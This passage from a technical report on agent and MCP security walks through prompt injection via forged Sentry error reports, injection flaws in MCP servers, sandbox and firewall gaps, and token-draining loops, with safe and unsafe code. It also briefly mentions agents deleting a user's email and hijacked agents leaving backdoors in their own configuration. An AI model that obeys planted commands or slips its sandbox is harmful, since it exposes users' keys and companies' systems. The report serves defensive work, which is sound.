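The system also takes more resources to run. Developers have to write and test a policy for every table with customer data, and PostgreSQL leaves row-level security off until someone enables it, so a forgotten table stays open. Private answers need a separate cache for each token, which reduces the savings from caching. A long job, such as a refund, may still be in progress when the customer's token expires or the company revokes it. Mindgard notes that nothing in the Tasks extension ties a task's lifetime to a token's, so the company has to decide whether the refund should stop.

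Some tasks, such as searching for fraudulent refund claims, also require many customers' records at once. The company could give that search to a separate agent that reads every booking but no text written by customers, though that text often contains the evidence of fraud.

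## Running code on the server or the user's machine

In most of the cases so far, an attacker could do only what the agent's tools offered. Remote code execution removes that limit. Someone who can run commands on a machine can read its files, use the credentials stored there and install programs, as far as the account running the commands allows. An attacker can get there in three ways:

- **The agent has a shell**, a program that carries out typed commands, and planted text persuades the model to use it.
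- **A tool handles its input unsafely.** It puts the model's argument into a command, a database query or a file path without checking it.
- **The software that launches or connects to MCP servers runs a value that the attacker supplied.** The model may play no part.

Removing the booking company's script tool would close only the first route.

### Forged error reports and coding agents

Coding agents usually have a shell because they need to run the code they write. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) describes how a stranger can reach that shell by submitting a false error report.

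Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running applications. A website that uses Sentry has a public key in its code, called a DSN, which lets visitors' browsers report errors. Anyone can copy the key and use it to send a report. Tenet sent reports with a "Resolution" section that contained a command and was laid out like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the open errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the command with the developer's privileges. The command ran a software package that Tenet controlled, which could then access cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories.

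The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the attack worked on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, with an 85% success rate in Tenet's controlled tests. The agents ran the command even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. The success rate is far above the 0.2% for a single attack against Opus 5 in Gray Swan's benchmark. Timing may explain part of the gap, since Tenet's tests came before the July results for Opus 5. The task probably matters too, because a developer who asks an agent to fix an error wants it to follow sensible repair advice, and the planted command looks like part of the job. Tenet sells security for agents, and nobody else has published a repeat of its tests.

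Tenet found 2,388 organisations with exposed DSNs, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*. A public DSN lets an outsider file a false error report, but the attack works only if a developer has also connected a coding agent to Sentry and asks it to work through the errors. The number of organisations that meet both conditions must be smaller.

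More than 100 agents ran the command, which executed Tenet's own test code. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* describes several Fortune 500 companies as compromised, but this was a researcher's demonstration. It was unusually realistic because it reached agents at real companies.

Tenet reported the problem on 3 June. Sentry declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one string. The filter does little because an attacker can reword the report. Sentry's refusal is easier to defend, since its service has to accept reports from strangers' browsers and developers need to see the text of an error. Sentry could label that text as untrusted, but the agents in Tenet's tests ignored such warnings. Sentry also does not control the host, where the decision to run a command is made.

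Tenet argues that security software misses the attack because every step is authorised. This explanation fits the command, which looks like a developer installing a package, better than it fits the next step, in which the package sends stolen keys to the attacker's server. A firewall that let the agent reach only approved destinations could block that connection.

In August Tenet extended the method to other services. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that planted text reached agents through Cloudflare and Datadog, and that nine of ten attempts on Claude Code succeeded in the Cloudflare set-up. With ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. Hijacked agents could reroute a company's email and web traffic around its firewall, or leave a backdoor in their own configuration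 and memory. The backdoor would let the attacker keep access after the developer had closed the false error.

### How a tool turns an argument into a command

An agent without a shell can still run commands if one of its tools starts a program and passes on the model's text. Suppose the booking company has a tool that searches old tickets, another that looks up a booking and a third that opens a ticket's attachment. Here is an unsafe and a safer version of each, in Python:

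```python
# COMMAND
# Unsafe: a shell interprets the whole line, including the model's text
subprocess.run(f"grep {term} tickets.log", shell=True)
# Safer: no shell, and -e marks the next item as a search term
subprocess.run(["grep", "-F", "-e", term, "tickets.log"])

# QUERY
# Unsafe: the model's text becomes part of the SQL statement
db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE id = '{booking_id}'")
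# Safer: the database receives the value separately
db.execute("SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE id = %s", (booking_id,))

# FILE PATH
# Unsafe: the name can lead out of the folder
text = open(f"/srv/tickets/{name}").read()
# Safer: find the real location, then check it
folder = Path("/srv/tickets").resolve()
path = (folder / name).resolve()
if not path.is_relative_to(folder):
    raise ValueError("outside the tickets folder")
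text = path.read_text()
```

In the unsafe search, the shell reads some characters as the end of one command and the start of another, so a search term that contains them can add a command. The safer version runs the search program `grep` directly, without the shell, so those characters are just text.

Running a program without a shell can still leave it open to argument injection. Many programs treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option, and some options write files or start other programs. An attacker who can choose the argument can therefore change what the program does without adding a command. In the example, `-e` prevents this by making `grep` treat the next item as a search term, even if it begins with a hyphen.

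The tool's schema gives little protection. It may require `term` to be a string, but that doesn't exclude harmful strings. The developer also can't rely on the model to refuse suspicious input, because the model may not be involved. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* points out that an MCP server accepts requests from any client that can send them, so an attacker who can reach a remote server directly doesn't need to go through an agent.

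### Three flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Anthropic publishes a reference MCP server for Git, the program developers use to track changes to their code. The security firm Cyata found three flaws in it:

| Identifier | Flaw | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | `git_init` creates a repository in any folder | The agent can turn folders outside the project into repositories |
| CVE-2025-68144 | `git_diff` passes its argument to Git unchecked | An injected option can overwrite a file |
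| CVE-2025-68145 | The server does not properly enforce its list of permitted repositories | The agent can work on repositories outside the list |

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server*, the flaws in the server affected default installations, and an attacker only had to influence something the assistant read, such as a project's README file. The flaws could load private files into the model's context, where another tool might access them, but did not themselves send data out.

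The Git server became more dangerous when connected alongside Anthropic's Filesystem server, which reads and writes files. Git filters run a command, set in the repository's configuration file, on each file as it enters or leaves the repository. The Git server alone let an attacker create a repository in a folder of their choice but gave them no simple way to write that configuration, and the Filesystem server alone could not start Git. With both connected, an attacker could plant text that made the agent create the repository, write the configuration and then run an ordinary Git operation, which would execute the attacker's command.

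Neither server offers a tool for running commands, so someone reviewing them separately would probably miss this. Techzine therefore recommends judging an agent's permissions as a whole.

Anthropic removed `git_init` from the server. Limiting the tool to permitted folders would have kept the function, but few users need an agent to create repositories, and removing the tool prevents its misuse. Infosecurity Magazine lists versions before 8 December 2025 as affected, but Techzine dates the patches to 17 December, so it is safest to update any version from before 18 December. Techzine adds that other servers may contain the same flaws if their developers closely copied the reference version. Updating Anthropic's package does not fix those copies.

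### Unchecked input in official servers

Akamai used an automated, AI-supported tool to examine about 300 official MCP servers, focusing on how each one communicates with the system behind it. The company published flaws in three of them.

The server for Apache Doris, a database for analysing large amounts of data, had the most elaborate defences. It verified each user's token, assigned a clearance level and checked queries before running them. But its query function accepted a database name, `db_name`, which it placed in front of the query without checking. An attacker could put SQL in the name and have Doris run it. The checker also looked only at the first part of the final statement, so it missed anything in the later parts.

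Sending values separately, as in the safer query above, would not have been enough here. Databases accept separate values for things like booking numbers but generally not for table and database names, which they need to plan the query. The developer has to check the name against a list of permitted ones. Apache patched the flaw, CVE-2025-66335, about a month after Akamai reported it.

StarTree's server for Apache Pinot, another analytics database, listened on every network interface and required no login when it ran over HTTP. It checked only that a query began with `SELECT`, so anyone who could reach the server could read any table. The flaw, CVE-2026-49257, received the maximum severity score of 10.0. Akamai writes that the flaw can allow a full takeover of the database, but the details it gives don't establish this, since a `SELECT` query normally reads data without changing it. StarTree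 added an optional login two weeks after the report, but Akamai says the weak query check is still there.

Alibaba's server for its managed databases also had a tool that required no login (CVE-2026-9680). The tool searches an index that may contain table names and descriptions of their structure. Alibaba declined to fix the flaw, which discloses information but does not run code. Knowing the tables' names and structure would help someone plan another attack.

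Akamai calls the three servers representative of a broader problem. Three out of about 300 is only 1%, and the company gives no total for weaknesses in the rest, so the review shows that well-known projects can have such flaws but cannot show how common they are. The Doris and Pinot flaws also have a narrower effect than the term "remote code execution" suggests, because the attacker's code is SQL and runs inside the database. The attacker would need a further step to reach the underlying machine.

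### Testing thousands of servers with VIPER-MCP

A program that scans source code can flag a suspicious line, but the line may be harmless if no agent would ever pass it a dangerous value. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, built a system that looks for flaws in the code and then tries to trigger them through a real agent. They collected 47,647 repositories from GitHub and kept 39,884 that contained MCP servers in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. The system works in five steps:

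1. It traces each tool argument through the source code. An alert follows if the argument reaches a function that runs a command, requests a web address or opens a file without an adequate check on the way.
2. It identifies the tool to which that piece of code belongs.
3. A language model writes four requests in different styles. Each is meant to make an agent call that tool with a harmful argument.
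4. An agent receives the requests while connected to a running copy of the server. Monitoring code inside the server records whether the argument arrives at the dangerous function.
5. If the agent chose another tool, the system rewords the request. If the agent chose the right tool but the argument did not get through, the system changes the argument. It then tries again.

The scan found 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which have received CVE identifiers so far. Sun and colleagues counted a flaw only if the attack had an observable effect.

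One flaw was in bytebot, an agent that operates a computer and has about 11,000 stars on GitHub. Its tool for writing files puts the destination path into a shell command that runs with administrator rights, so a request to save a file could run any command as the administrator of the container. Another flaw was in a tool for project messages in a server called lanhu-mcp. The tool takes a project number from a web address and uses it in a file path without checking that it is a number, so an attacker could supply text that leads to a different folder.

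The scan found about one flaw for every 376 repositories, which is a minimum. Sun and colleagues excluded tools whose purpose is to run commands, because running a command is then expected behaviour. They also excluded login and configuration faults, which would rule out much of what Akamai found. VIPER-MCP also misses some flaws. In a test on 130 servers with known flaws, it missed ten (7.7%), but it had discovered 67 of those flaws itself. If it found all 67 again, it missed ten of the other 63, or about 16%. The same overlap makes VIPER-MCP look better in comparison with two older scanners, which missed 64% and 73% of the servers.

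Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the servers in their main examples have few stars, so many of the 106 flaws may affect few people. They also gave the test agent each harmful request as its task. A stranger who plants text in a ticket would find an attack harder because the agent already has a different task and may ignore the text. The results show that the code is vulnerable when an agent passes it the wrong value, but not how often planted text would make an agent do so.

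### Attacks on the connecting software

In July 2025 the security company JFrog disclosed a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that lets applications built for local servers connect to remote ones. When a remote server requires a login, it tells the client which web address to open. JFrog's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) explains that mcp-remote did not handle this address safely, so a malicious server could supply one that ran a command on the user's machine.

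The attack happens while the program is still connecting, before the model has seen a tool description or written a call, so neither resistance to prompt injection nor a host that asks for approval of every tool call prevents it. The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, has a severity score of 9.6 and affects mcp-remote versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15. JFrog advises users to install 0.1.16 or later and to connect only over HTTPS. SC Media's *Critical mcp-remote flaw could enable RCE when connecting AI clients* reports that the server itself need not be malicious. Encryption matters because someone on the same network could intercept the connection and substitute the address.

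MCP Inspector, the testing program that the NSA cited, had a different fault. Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector* describes its two parts as a web page, where the developer works, and a proxy, which connects to the server under test. The proxy can launch local servers, so it has to be able to run commands. Before version 0.14.1, it did not check that a request came from the web page, so unauthenticated requests could launch commands over stdio, according to GitLab.

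The proxy ran on the developer's own machine, but outsiders could still reach it because web pages can make a browser send requests to programs on the same computer. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) reports that a malicious website could therefore run code on the machine of a developer who visited it. The flaw, CVE-2025-49596, has a severity score of 9.4. The NSA describes the cause as unverified input, but NIST, the US standards agency, classifies it more precisely as missing authentication, since the proxy would have been much safer running the same commands if it had checked who sent them.

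### Is launching a command a flaw?

A client starts a local MCP server by running a command, which usually comes from a configuration file. In April 2026 researchers at OX Security claimed that this design puts 200,000 servers at risk. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that they began with GPT Researcher, an application that let users add a local MCP server by entering its start command. The application's host machine ran any command they entered, and the application returned an error only afterwards if the command had not started a working MCP server. The researchers traced the behaviour through an adapter from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, to Anthropic's MCP code.

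Anthropic and LangChain both replied that this was expected behaviour. Anthropic said it was not "a valid security vulnerability" because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change", meaning a change to the configuration file that names the command.

The reply is convincing for a desktop application, because the user chooses the command and runs it on their own computer, where they could have typed it anyway. The late error message isn't evidence of a flaw either, because a client has to start a program to find out whether it is an MCP server.

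This reply doesn't work for a hosted service. A stranger may enter the command, which runs on the company's machine, and nobody at the company sees a request for permission. OX ran commands on six live services with paying customers, so some developers had left their services open to this. The reply is also weak when the agent itself can edit the configuration file, because a user who has allowed it to change files without asking will not see the new command before it runs.

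OX goes further and calls the problem an architectural failure that Anthropic should fix in its SDKs. That claim is harder to support, because an SDK function that starts a program receives a command with no sign of who wrote it, much like the functions for running commands in most programming languages. A list of permitted programs would help less than it appears to, because Python and similar launchers can run any code in their arguments. Application developers are better placed to prevent the attack, since they know whether a value came from their own settings or from a form on a website. OX's own work supports this view. OX made more than 30 disclosures and obtained ten CVE identifiers, and it says it helped patch many projects without any change to the protocol.

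Still, OX reasonably says that tens of thousands of developers cannot each be expected to discover the danger. Anthropic has since updated its security policy to say that developers should use stdio adapters with caution and are responsible for securing their own code. Such a warning takes little effort to write and would have been more useful before developers built the hosted services. The SDK could also make developers declare in advance which commands an application may start, including the arguments. This would inconvenience people who add servers often, but a hosted service rarely needs to let strangers add them.

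### Exposed servers and exploited servers

The large numbers in these reports mostly describe how many systems might be open to attack. The numbers of successful tests are much smaller:

| Source | Systems counted | What the researchers demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Tenet Security | 2,388 organisations with a public Sentry key | More than 100 agents ran test code |
| OX Security | 200,000 servers, by estimate | Commands ran on six live services |
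| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories scanned | 106 flaws triggered on test copies |
| Akamai | About 300 official servers reviewed | Flaws in three servers |

OX's estimate is about nine times the 21,643 servers that Kraishan found in the public registry in August 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one registered server can run on thousands of machines and many private servers never appear in the registry. A server is open to the attack OX describes only if someone else can supply the command that starts it. Most users of a local server choose that command themselves, so the number of servers that use stdio is a poor measure of the number at risk.

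None of these accounts names a victim of a criminal attack. For mcp-remote, MITRE's public record (MITRE, 2025) lists exploitation as "none", but that entry dates from 9 July 2025, the day JFrog published the flaw, so it doesn't cover any later attacks. Code execution can also leave few traces. An attacker can use a stolen cloud key from anywhere, and its owner may never connect the theft with an error report that a coding agent read weeks earlier.

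### What a sandbox isolates

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a program can reach. It accepts that hostile code may run and tries to contain the damage. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* sets out what a sandbox for a coding agent should restrict:

| Restriction | What it helps to prevent | NVIDIA's rating |
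|---|---|---|
| Connections to arbitrary network destinations | Sending data out or giving an attacker a remote shell | Mandatory |
| Writing files outside the project folder | Leaving programs behind that run later, or escaping the sandbox | Mandatory |
| Writing to configuration files anywhere | Adding commands that other software will run | Mandatory |
| Reading files outside the project folder | Searching the machine for private data | Recommended |
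| Sharing the host's kernel | Escaping through a flaw in the kernel | Recommended |

Ordinary containers on one machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape from a container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which adds another barrier but runs code somewhat slower and uses more memory.

The rule against editing configuration files applies even inside the project folder, where the agent otherwise needs write access. Coding tools read settings there that name commands to run at certain moments, including those that start local MCP servers. NVIDIA warns that these commands often run outside the sandbox. An agent that can edit the settings can therefore add a command that the host runs outside the sandbox at the next launch. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the whole development environment, including everything it starts.

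Containing each step separately can still leave a gap between steps. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes tests by Elad Meged of Novee Security on agents that process code automatically, with nobody checking each action. OpenAI's Codex has a sandbox by default, but when several stages shared a workspace, a later stage treated files left by an earlier one as trusted. When Google's Gemini CLI ran a command, it failed to enforce a restriction that the operator had configured. Operators should therefore test a sandbox by trying something it ought to block, because a setting in a configuration file doesn't prove that the sandbox works.

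### Credentials inside the sandbox

A sandbox protects the machine it runs on, but not the remote services that accept credentials stored inside it. Suppose a coding agent runs in a container that holds a GitHub token and can connect only to GitHub. Hostile code in the container cannot read the developer's other files or contact the attacker's server, but it can read the token, because the agent's own commands need to, and use it to change or delete any repository the token covers. The firewall allows the connection because the agent's legitimate work also requires access to GitHub, and GitHub receives a valid token from the expected address.

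The code in bytebot ran in a container too. An attacker who exploited the flaw would have had administrator rights only inside the container, which protected the host unless the attacker could escape it. The attacker could still have accessed any passwords or open sessions that the agent was using in the container.

NVIDIA advises keeping secrets out of the agent's environment and supplying them only where a task needs them. A proxy outside the sandbox can do this by attaching the credential to each approved request, as GitHub does in Agentic Workflows. Hostile code then has no token to copy, so the attacker cannot use it from another machine after the session ends. During the session, the code can still send requests through the proxy, which will attach the credential to them too. If the booking company's key were behind such a proxy, a planted script could still read every customer's records.

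## Flooding services and exhausting budgets

A stranger can cause trouble just by keeping the agent busy, without stealing data or running code. Suppose a ticket asks the booking company's agent to check a long list of hotels and to keep checking until every one has confirmed. This can run up the company's token bill and overload the database and other internal systems behind the agent's tools. If the agent can open web pages, it can also flood outside websites, such as the hotels', with requests.

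### How one ticket becomes 3,000 requests

The largest number of requests that an attacker can cause is a product of four numbers:

N = m × s × f × r

Here *m* is the number of planted messages, *s* the steps that the agent takes for each message, *f* the tool calls in each step, and *r* the number of times the software tries each call. Suppose the stranger files one ticket, the host allows 40 steps, the model writes 25 calls per step, and the client tries a failing call three times:

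1 × 40 × 25 × 3 = 3,000 requests

This is a ceiling. If every call succeeds at the first try, the total is 1,000.

Retries are the easiest factor to underestimate, because several pieces of software may each retry the same call. If the client, the MCP server and the database driver each try three times, one call can reach the database 27 times, and a limit of 1,000 calls allows up to 27,000 database requests. Developers can avoid this unintended multiplication by allowing retries in only one place.

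### Why long runs cost so much

The host sends the whole conversation to the model at every step, so the company pays for the early parts again and again. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total. If the first prompt has *P* tokens and every step adds *T* tokens, then *s* steps use this many input tokens:

s × P + (s × (s − 1) / 2) × T

With a first prompt of 2,000 tokens and 2,000 more at each step, 40 steps use 80,000 + 1,560,000 = 1.64 million input tokens, though the conversation is only 80,000 tokens long. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the total.

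*Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) calculates costs from July 2026 list prices, and its figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 imply $3 per million input tokens. Caching lowers the bill because a provider can charge less for the beginning of a prompt if it has already processed that part. The last column assumes that repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal rate and ignores any fee for storing them.

| Steps | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
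|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 110,000 | $0.33 | $0.09 |
| 20 | 420,000 | $1.26 | $0.23 |
| 40 | 1,640,000 | $4.92 | $0.71 |
| 80 | 6,480,000 | $19.44 | $2.38 |

Caching makes the repeated tokens cheaper but doesn't reduce their number, so the cost of a long run still grows roughly with the square of its length. The discount also depends on the beginning of the prompt staying the same. If a host shortens old messages to save tokens, the changed part is billed at the full rate at least once.

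A large tool result costs more the earlier it arrives, because the host resends it to the model at every later step. If a query returns 20,000 tokens of bookings at step 5 of 40, the host sends them 35 times, for a total of 700,000 tokens, or $2.10 without caching. The same result at step 35 costs $0.30. A tool that returns ten bookings at a time, with an option to request more, avoids most of this cost.

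Deleting old results costs even less, but the agent may need them later. Zhang and colleagues compared three policies on 12 tasks with two model providers: keeping every result, deleting old ones, and replacing old ones with short factual summaries written by ordinary software. On tasks padded with unneeded text, keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than the alternatives. On tasks that depended on earlier records, agents whose old results were deleted succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts with each provider. With summaries, they succeeded in 10 attempts with one provider and 11 with the other.

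### Attacks that leave the answer correct

Early attacks on agents' resources were easy to notice. According to *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the 2024 paper *Breaking Agents* showed that certain inputs push agents into repetitive or irrelevant actions, often causing the task to fail. A user who gets no answer will probably complain. In newer attacks, the agent still finishes its task, so the operator may not notice the problem until the bill arrives.

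Zhou and colleagues put the attack in a malicious MCP server. The server requires the model to fill one argument with a long, useless sequence, and holds back the real result until the model has done so several times. They tested six models on 464 questions from two collections of tool-use tasks. Mistral Large's average output rose from 87 tokens per question to 57,255, or 658 times as many. The smallest increase for any model was about 66 times. The attack worked and the answer was still correct in 76% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and the collection.

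The figure of 658 partly reflects how little the model normally wrote, and the agent was a simulation with canned tool results. Dong and Lu tried a similar attack on a real installation of OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email. They delivered it through a malicious skill, an add-on containing instructions for the agent. Input tokens rose by a factor of 2.7 to 16.4 across three models. The increase was smaller partly because an ordinary OpenClaw request already used 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens. The agents also wrote small scripts to produce the useless sequence instead of writing it out token by token. The most expensive run cost about $1.01, compared with $0.19 for an ordinary request, and did not return the right answer.

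Zhang and colleagues had a malicious tool return padded results along with a plausible reason to call it again. In their headline result, a session used 14,293 times as many input tokens as its first call. That ratio exaggerates the effect of an attack because it is high for any long session. The 40-step run in the table above would have a ratio of 820 without an attacker. Their dollar figures are more informative. The 69 attack sessions they had prices for cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most, while the most expensive of nine normal sessions cost $0.025.

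*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by a customer of a company that charges a flat subscription for its agent and lets customers add their own tools. The customer adds a tool that reports whether a directory has finished updating, then asks the agent to create a chat channel and to confirm that the update is complete before it stops. The tool's reports are true, but the update never finishes because other changes keep arriving, so the agent keeps calling the tool. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, tool calls rose from five to 200, at which point the host's limit ended the run.

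The tool and the request each looked harmless to a reviewer. In a smaller test, the agent never used the tool when given only the original request, and made five calls in total when the update had already finished. With the tool, the request and a steady stream of changes, it used all 40 of its available steps. Five commercial and open-source scanners flagged none of the 22 tools the researchers built.

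One variant ended normally after 22 calls because its tool checked only for the changes that were outstanding at the first query. Moving the wait out of the model would help more. With MCP's Tasks extension, for example, the client can check on a long job and run the model again once there is a result, so repeated status checks use no model tokens.

| Study | Attacker | Test system | Largest effect |
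|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | MCP server | Simulated agent | 658 times the output tokens |
| Dong and Lu | Installed skill | OpenClaw with real billing | 16.4 times the input tokens |
| Zhang and colleagues | Remote tool | Commercial model services | $3.40 for one session |
| Yu and colleagues | Paying customer | Selected tasks, simulated services | 94 times the requests to applications |

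All four are demonstrations by researchers, and the largest effects come from the settings most favorable to the attacker. Each session costs the company little, so an attacker who wants to hurt its budget needs many sessions, which a public ticket form makes easy to start.

### Loops that nobody planned

Agents also run up bills without an attacker. Sajjad Khan's *Token Budgets* (2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents in real use exceeded their budgets, each with a quotation from a user or maintainer. A retry loop that costs a few cents per attempt can add up to thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The paper is the best evidence from outside the laboratory, but it can't show how common the problem is, because Khan looked for failures and didn't count the agents that stayed within budget. He also lists 47 related entries, mostly about missing features that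 would have limited spending, and rightly excludes them from the total.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for the cause in source code. They define an infinite agentic loop as one in which an agent can keep repeating costly actions because no effective limit covers the repeated part. In the open-source project bisheng, for example, the code kept calling the model as long as its responses included a request for another web search, and added each search to the conversation. The loop could end only if the model gave a response without such a request.

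Their scanner examined 6,549 agent projects and flagged 74 such loops. The researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects, or 0.7% of the total. The true share is probably higher, since the scan left out agents that make no progress for reasons not visible in the code. Popular agent frameworks include step limits, but Hou and colleagues found that developers leave them out, set them so that they have no effect, or attach them to a part of the program other than the one that repeats.

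Agents can keep triggering each other indefinitely even if every run is short and ends within its step limit. Suppose the booking company's support agent sends a summary to the refund agent, whose reply opens a new ticket, which starts the support agent again. If every run starts two more, the tenth generation alone contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs. To stop this, the host has to give every run a record of the ticket that began the chain and count all runs in the chain against one budget.

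### Databases and other systems behind the tools

A single call can be enough to slow down a database. If the agent can run any SQL, planted text could make it combine every booking with every other booking. With 50,000 bookings, that query produces 2.5 billion rows. A read-only credential doesn't help, because the query changes nothing. PostgreSQL can cancel statements that run too long:

```sql
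ALTER ROLE support_agent SET statement_timeout = '5s';
```

This sets a default limit of five seconds for the agent's role. An agent that can run any statement can also change this setting, just as it can change the customer number in row-level security, so the limit is reliable only if the company gives the agent narrower tools.

Many small requests can have the same effect. In the most extreme result from Yu and colleagues, an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 sent about 2,720 requests to simulated applications for a task that normally took 29.

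A company that runs its own model shares its processors among all its users, so an attack on one conversation slows the others. When Zhou and colleagues ran ordinary work on the same machine as an attacked agent, the ordinary work ran at about half its normal speed on average. In the worst case, it fell from 5,093 to 1,738 tokens a second. A company that buys model use from a provider is more likely to notice the attack as a higher bill or an exhausted quota.

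Retries can turn a short fault into a long one. Suppose a database can answer 100 queries a second and usually receives 60. If a fault makes every query time out and the client tries each one three times, the database receives 180 a second and may stay overloaded after the fault has gone. Clients should wait longer after each failure and vary the wait at random, so that they don't all retry at the same moment.

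### Requests and messages to outsiders

If the 25 calls in each step fetch pages from one outside website, the ticket that cost the company $4.92 also leads to up to 3,000 requests to that site. At ten seconds per step, the run takes almost seven minutes, so the site receives about 7.5 requests a second. Most sites can handle that, and an attacker could send more from an ordinary laptop. The agent mainly helps the attacker hide, because the requests come from the booking company's address. The site's owner may block that address, and then the agent can't use the site for any customer.

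A few hundred emails are a lot for one person to receive, even though a mail server can handle them easily. They arrive under the company's name, and the company's mail provider may suspend its account, which would also stop booking confirmations.

There is little evidence of such floods in practice. A January 2025 report claimed that anyone could make ChatGPT's crawler flood a website, and a 2026 account describes an OpenClaw agent that sent hundreds of unwanted messages. Neither has been confirmed. The crawler flaw is plausible in principle, because if a crawler accepts a list of addresses without checking whether they all lead to the same site, a single request to the crawler will send that site one request for each address. The four attack experiments can't show whether such floods happen in practice, since the researchers deliberately kept their traffic on test systems.

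### Retries that pay twice

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Looking up a booking and setting its status to "cancelled" are both idempotent, but paying a refund is not.

Suppose an agent calls a tool to refund a customer €180. The payment goes through, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The client can't distinguish this from a payment that never happened, and if it retries, each retry sends the customer another €180. The same fault can send a customer duplicate messages.

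The NSA points out that MCP does not enforce idempotency and that developers often overlook it. The `id` field in a tool call doesn't solve the problem, because it matches a reply to a request and doesn't tell the server to ignore a repeat. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same whenever software repeats the same operation:

```sql
CREATE TABLE refunds (
  refund_key   text PRIMARY KEY,
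  booking_id   text NOT NULL,
  amount_cents integer NOT NULL,
  status       text NOT NULL DEFAULT 'pending'
);

INSERT INTO refunds (refund_key, booking_id, amount_cents)
VALUES ('ticket-881:refund-1', 'B-2041', 18000)
ON CONFLICT (refund_key) DO NOTHING;
```

The first request adds a row. The server then makes the payment and changes the status to "paid". If a repeated request has a key that is already in the table, the server adds no row and returns the stored status without paying again. All copies of the server must share this table, because under the July 2026 version of MCP a retry may reach a different copy.

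The server can still crash after paying but before it updates the row. The status then stays "pending", just as it would if no payment had been made. The server should therefore send the same key to the payment service, which can detect a repeated request if it supports such keys.

A client that makes a new key for every tool call avoids paying twice when its own software repeats the call. But the model may respond to the error by writing a second call, which gets a new key and causes a second payment. Software outside the model should therefore build the key from the ticket and the refund. The company also needs a rule for the rare ticket that warrants two refunds, such as requiring a member of staff to approve the second.

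Messages need keys for the same reason. Comparing their text isn't enough, because a model that tries again will often word the message differently.

The NSA also recommends that messages carry an expiry time and data that lets a server detect copies. This stops an attacker from resending a recorded valid request, but it doesn't stop a model from writing the same request again, because the second call is a new message with a valid expiry time.

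### Where each limit belongs

A resource limit works only if the component enforcing it has access to what it must count. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula et al., 2026) assigns each attack on MCP systems to the first component that can stop it. It makes the host responsible for resource limits because the host has access to the model's output and the state of the task before any tool runs. The paper's assignments come from reasoning about the architecture, not tests, but the token arithmetic supports this one, since the host can measure the length of the whole conversation while a server has access only to its own calls.

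| Limit | Where it belongs | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Step limit | Host, covering the whole run and any agents it starts | Length of the loop |
| Spending cap | Host, before each model call, with an account limit at the provider as a backstop | Total cost |
| Rate limit | Gateway or MCP server | Calls per minute from all clients |
| Time and size limits | Database and MCP server | Cost of a single query or result |
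| Circuit breaker | Between the MCP server and the service it calls | Calls to a service that is failing |
| Message limit | Message server | Messages to one recipient |

A circuit breaker is software that stops forwarding calls after repeated failures. After five timeouts in a minute, it might reject every call for the next 30 seconds, then let one through as a test. If that call succeeds, normal service resumes. The pause gives an overloaded database time to recover, which a step limit can't do because it applies regardless of the database's condition.

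A spending cap has to block a call before the money is spent. The host can count the tokens in a prompt before sending it, but it knows the maximum length of the answer only if it sets a limit. Two runs that check the same budget at the same time may also each find enough money for one more call and together overspend. The host should therefore reserve the maximum cost of each call before sending it, then return the unused amount to the budget.

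Zhou and colleagues found that caps on tokens and tool calls did not stop their attack, which used up whatever the cap allowed while the agent still finished the task. This is a reason to set the cap close to what normal tasks use. If the booking company allowed 20 steps, five calls per step and two tries, the maximum for one ticket would fall from 3,000 requests to 200. A hundred tickets could still cause 20,000 requests, so the company also needs to limit how many tickets one sender can submit.

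Few public MCP servers have such limits. Zhang and colleagues searched the code of 3,830 repositories and found such safeguards in 71. This count is weak evidence of how well agents are protected, because they searched server and connection software but argue that the host should enforce the limits.

### How a limit can shut out real customers

Strict limits can also stop legitimate tasks. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a limit of five tool steps in a row interrupted all 60 runs of legitimate tasks that needed eight to 12 steps. With a fixed cap of $0.10, an agent finished 13 of 24 longer tasks. When the host released a few more cents after confirming that the agent had reached a set milestone, it finished 22, and the average cost rose only from $0.099 to $0.113. The comparison used a single model, and someone had to define the milestones for each task.

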